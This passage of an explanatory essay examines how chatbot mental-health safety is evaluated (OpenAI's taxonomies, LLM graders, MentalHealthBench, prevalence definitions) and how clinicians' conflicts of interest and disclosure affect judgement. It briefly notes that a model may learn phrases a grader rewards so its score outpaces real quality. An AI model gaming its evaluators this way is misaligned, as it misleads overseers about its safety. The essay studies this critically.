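This is fairly good evidence that the taxonomies changed the model, but weaker evidence that clinicians did, because training a model against a detailed guide would raise its score on that guide no matter who wrote it. An outsider would need to compare the taxonomy before and after the clinicians reviewed it to measure their influence.

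### Can the graders be trusted?

OpenAI scores the hard test sets with language models, which are known to grade generously. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues compared how automated judges and human experts rated answers to therapeutic conversations. The automated judges gave systematically higher scores. They were reasonably reliable on whether an answer gave useful guidance, but less reliable on whether it was safe. In *CounselBench*, a test that uses expert ratings of answers to mental-health questions, automated judges also overrated answers and missed safety concerns that the human experts had identified.

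Neither study tested OpenAI's own graders, which may be better. Even a lenient grader can show which of two models is safer if it is equally lenient with both. But if the newer model has learned the phrases that the grader rewards, its score will rise faster than the quality of its answers, and only a human reader will notice.

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, and how this affects the results depends on why they disagreed. Suppose first that each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random. Two such clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, which is in OpenAI's range. Now suppose that GPT-4o actually gave 40 bad answers in every 100 and the new model gave 10, a fall of 75%. The clinicians would mark 43 of GPT-4o's answers as bad (34 of the 40 bad ones, plus 9 good ones by mistake) and about 22 of the new model's, so the fall would appear to be 49%.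 Random mistakes would therefore make the update look less successful than it was, and could be one reason why the clinicians' figures are lower than the automated ones.

But clinicians also disagree about what a good answer is. One may want the chatbot to ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide, while another wants it to refer the user to a human as soon as possible. Then there is no true number of bad answers for their ratings to estimate, and the result depends on how many clinicians of each kind the company has recruited. OpenAI says it studies these disagreements to see where professional opinion differs, but it has not said which side it takes.

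### MentalHealthBench

In September 2026, OpenAI released a mental-health test that other people can run. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad, ready-made criteria for success. Developers therefore had little idea of how models handled everything else, such as a difficult relationship, everyday stress or worry about a friend. More than 80 licensed mental-health experts worked on the new test.

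OpenAI's MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automated Chinese news brief. The conversations range from everyday problems to emergencies, and the simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers. The experts involved came from 22 countries. The scoring uses 5,262 weighted criteria, a little over four per conversation.

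Criteria written for a particular conversation can capture things that a general rule would miss. For example, a good answer to a frightened carer is not a good answer to a teenager who is hiding self-harm from his parents. If the criteria are weighted, somebody also has to decide how many points each one is worth. In an invented example, an answer earns 10 points for asking directly about suicidal thoughts, 5 for giving a crisis line and 5 for acknowledging the user's feelings. A warm reply that gives the crisis line but never asks about suicide scores 10 out of 20, and so does a blunt reply that only asks. If the crisis line is worth 10 points instead, the same warm reply scores 60% and the same blunt reply 40%. Under either weighting, clinicians who wanted the direct question and clinicians who wanted the referral could all say that the test includes their criterion.

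Synthetic conversations protect the privacy of people in distress and let OpenAI share the test freely, but they are probably tidier than real ones. A benchmark like this scores what the chatbot writes and does not measure what happens to the person afterwards. According to DoNews, OpenAI stresses that the benchmark is no substitute for professional care.

### How the definition changes the size of the problem

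MentalHealthBench treats everyday stress as part of mental health, whereas the usage figures OpenAI published in 2025 counted only signs of serious trouble. The choice of definition can greatly change how large the problem appears. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* by applying two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection.

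The narrow definition required a real, identifiable person to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) qualified. The broad definition included any conversation in which mental health came up, even as a side topic, and 30,394 (4.90%) qualified, 23 times as many from the same set. A student who wants help with an essay on depression would count under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

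These counts are approximate as well. The researchers sorted the conversations with a language model and had two people check a random sample of 370. The model flagged 87% of the conversations that the reviewers considered to be about mental health, but they judged that about a third of the conversations it flagged were not. The collection is also public, and people probably confide less in a service that shares their chats. These limitations are far too small to explain a 23-fold gap.

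The two reviewers agreed on 94% of the sample and OpenAI's clinicians on 71–77%, but these figures can't be compared directly. Most conversations have nothing to do with mental health, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time by chance. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved. Here kappa was 0.65, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. If OpenAI's clinicians had judged half of the answers to be desirable, their kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, and a more uneven split would make it lower. OpenAI's clinicians also had the harder task, since it is easier to tell whether a conversation is about mental health than whether the reply was good.

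OpenAI's figures depend on whether it counts users or messages and on which signs it includes. The company reported possible signs of psychosis or mania among 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages. The suicide figures also differ in definition. The 0.15% figure for users counts only explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the 0.05% figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

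The definition also affects how safe a chatbot looks. Suppose a model fails in 20 of 100 crisis conversations. If the developer adds 900 milder conversations to the count, and the model fails in 9 of those, its failure rate drops from 20% to 2.9% even though its answers have not improved. McBain and colleagues recommend reporting crises, requests for clinical help, and broader emotional or interpersonal conversations separately. Good results in milder conversations, such as those about homesickness, would then not hide poor handling of crises. They add that safety requirements may apply only to conversations recognised as being about mental health, so a narrow definition can also reduce a company's responsibilities.

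### Who decides what a good answer is?

OpenAI wrote the standard behind its October results, so even if everyone involved was honest, the results would mainly show that the model had learned OpenAI's taxonomy. If the taxonomy is wrong about something, a higher score means the chatbot makes that mistake more consistently.

Outsiders can debate one of OpenAI's published examples, in which a user says they prefer talking to an AI over talking to real people. In the model answer, ChatGPT says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace them, and encourages the user to connect with others. It also promises "I can be here anytime" and finishes by asking why talking to it feels easier. A therapist might defend that question because it invites the user to reflect, and an abrupt goodbye could feel like a rejection. Another might object that a chatbot should not advertise its constant availability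 to someone who is withdrawing from people, or end on a question that keeps the conversation going. heise online remarked that the reply could have been much more neutral. OpenAI has a commercial interest in people returning to ChatGPT, so it should not have the final say on judgements like this.

Outsiders who apply a different standard can judge chatbots less favourably. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Many of those answers would have passed a test that rewarded recognising distress but failed one that required a referral.

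OpenAI's best reply is that it has begun to publish its tests, so people who distrust its grading can do their own. Researchers have already done this with HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out the conversations relevant to mental health, and clinicians checked the selection in two blinded rounds. The team mixed in some plainly irrelevant conversations to catch reviewers who were approving everything. The final set has 610 conversations, and the team released the models' answers, the grades and the code so others can check the work.

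That makes the scores more credible, because a critic no longer has to take the company's word for them and can change the weights or drop a criterion to see whether the ranking of models changes. But Flathers and colleagues still had to choose from conversations that OpenAI had supplied. Re-scoring can expose badly marked answers, but it is a poor way to find what the test left out. Once a test is public, developers can also train their models on it, deliberately or not, which makes the scores less informative.

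Outside groups can avoid the first problem by writing their own tests. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk conversations, was developed with help from people who have experienced mental illness and relies on clinicians trained by its researchers to apply the same criteria. Kivira Health partly funded the work and employs some of its authors, so there is reason to question its definition of a good answer too. Transluce has released its scoring criteria and more than 50,000 simulated conversations, so critics can apply a different standard to the same answers.

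The figures that matter most to the public are the hardest to re-score. OpenAI's estimated falls of 65% to 80% come from private conversations, some with people in crisis, and the company has good reason not to publish those. It could still publish the full taxonomies behind the estimates without compromising privacy, because a guide to good and bad answers need not contain any user's words. Clinicians outside the company could then at least debate whether OpenAI counted the right answers as failures.

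## Conflict of interest: what it is and whether it changes judgement

A psychiatrist who works for an AI developer may rate a chatbot's answers as she would if nobody were paying her, but outsiders cannot easily check. Clinicians disagree in good faith about what a good answer is, so a lenient rating could come from her training, her temperament or her employer's influence, and she may not know which. Medicine has long had the same problem with doctors who take money from drug companies, and most of the useful thinking on conflicts of interest comes from that field.

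### A risk, not an accusation

Most medical definitions of conflict of interest come from a definition by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). Steinbrook's *Medical Journals, the News Media and Conflict of Interest* (2004) quotes it as a set of conditions in which judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". In 2009 a US Institute of Medicine committee changed this from a tendency to a risk of undue influence. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence "professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest".

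For a clinician at an AI developer, the primary interest is usually the safety of the people who use the chatbot. If she publishes results, their accuracy is also a primary interest. Secondary interests include pay, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. The committee considers most of these legitimate and objects only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. A conflict exists "whether or not a particular individual or institution is actually influenced".

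Bias, unlike a conflict of interest, is an actual distortion of judgement, and money is only one of its causes. *Understanding Bias*, by the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum (2015), also lists fatigue, hunger and the memory of a patient who died. A psychiatrist who once lost a patient to suicide may rate chatbots harshly without having any conflict of interest, while a colleague with shares in the developer rates them fairly. Corruption is knowingly trading a judgement for a benefit. Proving it requires investigating what someone did, whereas anyone who knows the terms of a clinician's job can see whether she has a conflict of interest.

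Clinicians can also have a *dual loyalty*, owing duties both to an employer and to the people their work affects, as prison doctors do. This is close to what the committee calls a conflict of obligation, in which either duty could plausibly come first. A staff psychiatrist who learns of a dangerous flaw may have promised to keep the company's secrets but believe that users ought to know. Her salary gives her a conflict of interest, but her promise would bind her even if she were unpaid.

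The committee disagrees with the reply, often given by people who are told they have a conflict, that others should judge their work and not their finances. It argues that patients usually can't judge the work, and that experts who can may find a mistake only after it has done harm. Many decisions are also close, with respectable reasons on either side, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians suggest. The committee also dislikes the phrase "perceived conflict of interest" because it suggests that a conflict becomes real only once somebody has let it influence them.

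Some conflicts are much worse than others. The committee judges the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It judges the possible harm by the importance of the primary interest, the number of people a decision affects, and how accountable the person is to anyone independent.

### Five cases

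A salaried psychiatrist who has to advise on delaying a launch might own company shares worth $1 million. If she expects a delay to lower the share price by 2%, she expects to lose $20,000 on paper. Her salary would stay the same either way, at least until her next review. The shares may also give her a reason to be careful, because many lawsuits could cost her far more than a delay. Her incentive depends heavily on when she can sell. If the harm would take two years to come to light and she can sell in six months, she has a financial reason to stay silent. Her conflict is serious because she also has a long relationship with the company, wide discretion and perhaps nobody outside to answer to. Taking away the shares would reduce the conflict, but she would still depend on the company for her living.

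A reviewer who earns an hourly fee has less at stake. The fee is the same whether she marks an answer safe or unsafe, she follows written criteria, and hundreds of others mark answers too. Her interest is in getting the next contract. The company can also shift the results without changing anyone's judgement, through its choice of whose contracts to renew. Suppose it starts with 50 strict and 50 lenient reviewers, and in each round renews the contracts of 60% of the strict and 90% of the lenient. After two rounds, strict reviewers make up about 31% of those who remain, even though all of them have marked honestly.

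An unpaid adviser still has a conflict of interest if her research needs the company's data. The committee gave two main reasons for concentrating on money: it is easier to measure than other interests, and drug companies exert influence mainly through it, since they cannot hand out scientific prizes. An AI developer can offer something close to a prize, which is access to conversations that no rival researcher can study. A professor whose next three papers depend on that access has a lot to lose by annoying the company. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, argue that there is no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts. Non-financial conflicts are harder to measure, but access to data usually comes with a written agreement, which a company could publish.

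An adviser who owns a rival mental-health product may have interests that conflict with the developer's. She might gain if the chatbot refused to discuss feelings and sent its users elsewhere, especially to her, so advice that sounds cautious could still be self-serving. She would also hear about the company's plans before her competitors did. OpenAI's council has included a co-founder of a company that makes digital games for mental health, which would be a mild version of this conflict if the games compete with ChatGPT at all. An adviser like this might still be worth having if someone without a competing product also weighs her advice.

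The last case is a professional body that works with a developer while issuing guidance on AI. The institution has the conflict, even if none of its staff gains anything. It may want the developer's money, or a say in what the developer builds. The possible harm is larger than with one reviewer, whose marks affect a small part of a model, because many psychologists may follow their association's guidance. The American Psychological Association (APA) is in this position. It works with OpenAI, and its new centre has four AI developers as founding supporters. It also has an opposing interest, because its members could lose work to chatbots.

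Ties to a company are easy to miss when they run through another organisation. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings at which outside advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, voted on drugs between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a representative of patients or consumers was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At about 11%, the funders included the maker of the drug under review. Kanter and Mankowitz included unpaid roles in their count, and they did not test whether the ties changed any votes.

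### The APA and the Defense Department

The APA has had a painful experience of divided loyalty. After the September 11 attacks, military psychologists advised on the interrogation of detainees at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. In 2005 an APA task force decided that psychologists could ethically take part in such work within limits. Most of its voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. In 2014 the journalist James Risen accused the association of helping the government justify abusive interrogations, and the APA's board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate.

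In a report made public in July 2015, Hoffman concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's ethical guidelines loose enough not to restrict the department more than its own rules already did. He found that their main motive was to win the department's favour. The department did not need bribes to have this influence, because it employed a great many psychologists and had long helped the profession grow. The APA had obligations both to its military members, who wanted clear rules for difficult work, and to the detainees, who had no voice in the association.

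The APA apologised, and several senior officials left. In August 2015 its governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national-security interrogations.

Some of the people Hoffman criticised have disputed his findings ever since. They say that the military had already adopted rules against abuse, that the task force meant to reinforce those rules, and that he ignored evidence of this. In 2017 five of them sued the APA, Hoffman and his law firm for defamation. The dispute is about what the officials intended, which outsiders can seldom establish. But anyone could have seen the conflict of interest in 2005 without knowing those intentions, because people with military ties were writing ethical rules for military work. That was enough reason to ask for a different task force.

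### Does it change what people decide?

The best evidence on clinicians comes from an experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess people for the courts. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues trained more than 100 of them to use two standard tests of how likely a sexual offender is to reoffend, then hired them to score case files. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, all the experts received the same four files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which is big for people using the same test on the same offender.

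Lawyers choose experts who already lean their way, so comparing experts in real trials can't show whether being hired changes anyone's opinion. In this experiment, the researchers assigned the experts to sides, which rules out that explanation. Not every expert showed the effect, and Murrie thinks most people in the field try to be objective. A courtroom also has two declared sides, while a reviewer at an AI developer may feel she is on both the users' side and the company's. Still, scoring a file against set criteria is a lot like grading a chatbot's answer. A developer could repeat the experiment cheaply by giving its reviewers identical answers and telling half the reviewers that a competitor's model wrote the answers.

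FDA advisory committees provide evidence from real decisions. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011 with the members' reported financial interests. She expressed the differences as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from members without financial ties. The last column below converts them into percentages, assuming that members without ties split evenly.

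| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for voting the sponsor's way | Share voting the sponsor's way if members without ties split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | about 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | about 54% |
| A seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | about 83% |

The figure for advisory boards is notable because AI developers are now setting up advisory councils. But a company presumably invites people who already think well of its drugs, and they might have voted the same way without the invitation. The analysis can't determine whether serving on a board changed their votes. The roles also differ, since FDA committee members advise a regulator about a company's product, whereas OpenAI's council advises the company itself and has unanimously opposed it at least once.

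Members with ties to several firms may have shown little or no bias because their interests cancelled out, or because companies all want to consult the same respected people. If the interests cancelled out, a clinician who advises OpenAI, Google and Anthropic should worry outsiders less than one who advises only OpenAI. But the interests would not cancel out on questions where all three companies want the same answer, such as whether the law should limit how long people can talk to a chatbot.

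Other studies of the same committees found less evidence that conflicts affected votes. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours strict rules, studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, it found only a "weak relationship" between some conflicts and votes, and concluded that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. The group still recommended excluding members with large conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, a later economic analysis, found a weak link between ties and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a tie. With a broader definition, members with ties were *less* likely to vote for approval. Expertise was more strongly linked to votes than money was.

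Financial conflicts of interest seem to have a moderate effect on written recommendations. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, combined studies of these documents and of review articles. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the product, with a plausible range of 1.09 to 1.44. For guidelines alone the estimate was also 1.26, but *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports a range of 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect on guidelines. Professional interests could matter as much. In a study of 12 guidelines, those with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening, although a result from such a small sample could be due to chance.

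### When the company pays for the study

Companies also pay for whole studies, and there is much more evidence about the effects of this. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If 40 in every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 51 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. The review had too little data on harmful effects to draw a useful conclusion.

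The sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment, and about equally well on the other standard checks of study methods. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, which a reader who checked only the methods would have missed.

Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" better results, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of this kind can support. Companies may get better results because they pay to test their more promising drugs, or test them against weak competitors. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) found evidence that they do both. To account for this, Oostrom compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its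 maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics studied, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved.

Most of that gap came from selective publication. Trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to reach a journal. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. The doctors who ran the trials may have judged every patient fairly, but readers would still have seen a flattering picture of the drug because the company influenced which results were published. AI developers that keep their clinicians' evaluations private and publish only a selection could create the same bias, and reviewers with no conflicts of interest could not correct it.

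Comparisons of ties with outcomes can't show why any particular person decided as she did, or what she would have decided without the money, however many votes or trials they include. Rosenbaum points out that nobody can randomly assign some doctors to want tenure and others to want rich stock returns. The forensic experiment comes close to that kind of assignment, but it lasted weeks, and a career at a company may last for decades. The evidence justifies caution about people with ties as a group, but it is far too weak to justify calling any one of them biased.

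### The argument from expertise

Some doctors accept that conflicts create a risk and still think that rules against them do more harm than good. Rosenbaum made the best-known case in three articles for the New England Journal of Medicine in 2015. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. Companies seek out the people who know most, so expertise and ties tend to go together.
2. A rule that excludes people with ties will therefore exclude many of the best experts.
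3. Less expert replacements will make worse decisions, and the harm from these will outweigh the bias that the rule removes.
4. Committees and journals should therefore not exclude experts merely because they have ties.

Rosenbaum's main example is a set of 2013 American guidelines that recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, to many more people. Critics said that drug companies would benefit most, and 7 of the 15 committee members had current or past ties to industry. But as Policy & Medicine's *“Reconnecting the Dots — Reinterpreting Industry–Physician Relations” Provides A Balanced Look* (2015) recounts, members with current ties could not vote on the recommendations, an independent contractor chose the studies, and most statins were available as cheap generics. Two of the critics had relied on an article, co-written by one of them, that exaggerated the drugs' side effects and later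 needed a correction. Rosenbaum worried that patients would refuse a useful drug because they believed their doctors had been bought.

The first step is plausible. Rosenbaum told IRB Advisor, in *The doc who kicked the hornet's nest*, that companies ask the best researchers to collaborate, so keeping them off panels means "you lose the people who know the most". Many researchers also turn to companies because public grants have run out. Her critics reply that most ties have little to do with expertise. In *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell (2015) cite 4.45 million payments from industry to American doctors and teaching hospitals in five months of 2013, worth almost $3.7 billion, an average of about $830 each. They accept research funding and genuine scientific consulting, but see no excuse for free meals and travel. Roy Poses, a doctor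 at Brown University, told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ that medicine's dependence on company money came from reversible political decisions.

The critics can draw on experience for the second step. Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell are all former senior editors of the New England Journal of Medicine, which published Rosenbaum and in the 1990s barred authors with ties from writing editorials and review articles. In *What the New England Journal of Medicine did*, Kassirer (2011) recalled that he sometimes had to work down a list of names but never had to settle for someone who knew too little. He thought that people a little less involved in the work often brought a fresher view. This is an editor's opinion of his own policy, so it is not very strong evidence. Finding one author for an editorial is also easier than filling a committee on a rare disease. The economic analysis of the FDA's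 committees found that a law restricting conflicts did reduce expertise, and that the new committees voted for approval more often.

That last finding also supports the third step, and it counts against the expectation that an unconflicted committee will be tougher on companies. Rosenbaum adds that hostility to industry is a bias too, and that a panel made up entirely of people who refuse company money may have plenty of it. This is a fair point, but Steinbrook and colleagues think it misses the purpose of the rules. In their view, the rules matter because editors and readers can't know whether money has swayed an expert, and nobody expects a judge with a stake in a case to prove that she could be fair. Their objection is weaker when other people can check the work. A writer in The New Republic proposed putting the data from published trials online so that anyone could look for every kind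 of bias.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth does not quite follow, because a committee can listen to an expert without giving her a vote. The statin committee did this, and Rosenbaum cites it in the guidelines' defence. Rosenbaum and her critics agree on more than their language suggests. She thinks scientists who invent a treatment should not usually test it on people themselves, and her critics say much the same.

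How well the argument applies to chatbots depends on the question a clinician has to answer. Studying how a suicidal person's messages change over several weeks requires a developer's private data, so expertise on that subject comes partly from having ties to a developer. But any experienced clinician can judge whether a chatbot should ask a frightened teenager directly about suicide, and a great many clinicians have never worked for an AI developer. A company could have its own psychiatrists explain what they see in the data, and let people who receive neither money nor data from it define what counts as an unsafe answer.

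## What disclosure does and does not do

A developer can disclose an expert's ties instead of removing them. *Disclosure* means telling the people who rely on an expert about her payments, shares, roles and other connections. Policies on conflicts of interest vary widely, but Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all include disclosure. It is popular partly because it demands little. The journalist James Surowiecki wrote of Wall Street in 2002 that full disclosure "requires no substantive change".

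People expect disclosure to warn the audience, discourage ties that would look bad in public, and give researchers enough records to study large numbers of ties. The evidence differs considerably for each and is weakest for warning the audience, which is the purpose most people have in mind.

### Warning the audience

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps only if the listener can judge roughly how far the conflict has shifted the advice and adjust by that much, and if the disclosure does not make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

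Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the guess was too high. In one group, estimators could read about this conflict in a note in large bold type under the suggestion.

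| Average per jar (true average value $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

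Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. The advisers' suggestions rose by $4, but the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50, so the estimators did not discount the advice enough. Cain suggests that advisers may feel freer to bias their advice once the listener "has been warned", or may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount it.

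The typical error grew by $1.55 with disclosure, even though the guesses in the last column of the third row average almost exactly the true value. Individual guesses were more scattered. The students also tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the right answer by accident.

Cain and his colleagues dealt with that problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when they did not disclose this and $255,000 when they did. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but the effects on earnings were similar to those in the coin experiment, where disclosure had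 left estimators poorer and advisers richer.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students about quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone who wanted a high or a low answer. The warnings had no significant effect.

Disclosure can put pressure on the listener too. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments by Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Cain, which found that people who learn of an adviser's conflict worry that the advice is untrustworthy but also feel pressure to follow it, because turning it down would look like an accusation. The pressure eases when they can decide out of the adviser's sight. A patient whose therapist recommends ChatGPT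 and mentions that she consults for OpenAI may therefore find the advice harder to disregard than someone reading a council member's article about ChatGPT at home.

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when listeners learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found less bias when listeners could punish bad advisers, and Sah found less among advisers reminded of a professional norm to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, for example, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value. Many gave figures outside it, and listeners could often discover this before the next round. Those advisers knew their figures were false, whereas most conflicted doctors believe what they tell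 their patients.

Cain helped run the experiments he is defending, so he has an intellectual stake in this dispute, although his article declares no conflicts of interest. His objection still applies well to chatbots. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of answers, so a lenient rating is nearly always defensible, and nothing later reveals which rating was correct. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later coin-jar experiment, suggests that mandatory disclosure can worsen bias and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Clinicians at an AI developer do not compete for the public's business, so the public lacks that protection too.

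### How doctors and reviewers read a declaration

The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 study by Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues, who tested 269 specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor read summaries of three trials of invented drugs. The researchers varied the quality of the methods and the funding statement, which named a drug company or the US National Institutes of Health, or was absent. The doctors recognised the better methods, but at any given level of quality they found company-funded trials less believable and were less willing to act on them.

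So disclosure did make doctors more skeptical, perhaps too skeptical. According to Petrie-Flom Center (2012), Kesselheim's team worried that doctors had marked down even large, well-designed trials, and argued that a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. The Incidental Economist replied that the doctors might have been rational, because they cannot see from a summary what data a company has withheld or which trials it never published. This is a good reply, since selective publication accounted for most of the advantage that Oostrom found for manufacturers' psychiatric drugs, but it leaves open how much doctors should discount company-funded trials.

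Two later experiments found little or no effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used 75 real company-funded trials and 354 French general practitioners. Adding the funder and the researchers' conflicts of interest to a trial's summary lowered confidence in its conclusions by 0.4 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. The experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect, so a modest one may exist. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) tested 395 Dutch psychiatrists, who read a summary of a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. They rated its credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 with a company-funding statement and 4.76 without. Yet the same psychiatrists later rated their agreement that drug companies can influence results at 8 out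 of 10.

The difference may be due to study design. The doctors in Kesselheim's study read three summaries with different funders and could compare them, while the French and Dutch doctors read only one. A declaration may therefore be more useful when readers can compare it with others than when it appears alone at the end of an article.

The most realistic test took place at a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly assigned reviewers to receive authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations or not. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers over nearly four years. Reviewers who received the declarations gave an average overall score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from the others. For papers with declared conflicts, the averages were 2.96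 and 2.85. That difference could be chance, and declarations that worked as a warning would have lowered the scores.

Reviewers told the researchers that conflicts of interest mattered and that they could correct for them. But when asked what score they would have given in the other group, they named almost the same score they had actually given. One could defend this as judging the paper on its merits, although a reviewer sees only the manuscript and not what a company left out of it.

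### Open Payments and deterrence

Disclosure might still improve advice if the prospect of publicity led experts to refuse some ties or companies to stop offering them. *From symbolism to substance*, a comparison of American disclosure laws, sets out the reasoning that visible payments expose a company to criticism and regulators' attention, so the company becomes more cautious about making them.

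The largest test of disclosure is the US register of payments to doctors. A 2010 law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, requires drug and medical-device manufacturers and their distributors to report what they give to doctors, teaching hospitals and six other kinds of practitioner, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. Because companies file the reports, doctors cannot leave out a payment, by accident or on purpose, though they can dispute an entry.

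CMS's *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026) divides the reports into three categories: general payments, which include meals, travel, gifts and speaking fees; research payments; and ownership stakes held by doctors or their immediate families. In 2026 a company need not report a payment worth less than $13.82 unless the recipient's total for the year passes $138.13, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. A company that bought a doctor ten $13 lunches would not have to report them, but if it bought an eleventh, it would have to report them all. A lunch in January 2025 became public only in June 2026, and companies can ask for a longer delay on research payments for new products. The law does not prohibit any payment.

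Disclosure seems to have reduced the number of free meals doctors receive. In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) compared payments by four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019 in Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with payments in neighbouring states that did not. After the national law took effect, the number of doctors receiving meals fell by almost 900 a year more in the average neighbouring state than in Massachusetts or Minnesota. Spending on travel showed no significant change in the main analysis. The researchers could not compare consulting and speaking fees, which are often larger, because the older records defined them inconsistently. Each comparison used only 16 yearly figures, so the results are fairly fragile.

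Companies reported a record $14.67 billion in total payments for 2025, up from about $13.2 billion the year before, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*. Research accounted for $9.5 billion of this, and general payments rose from $3.33 billion to $3.92 billion. Payments might have grown faster without the register, but it has clearly not shamed doctors or companies into ending them.

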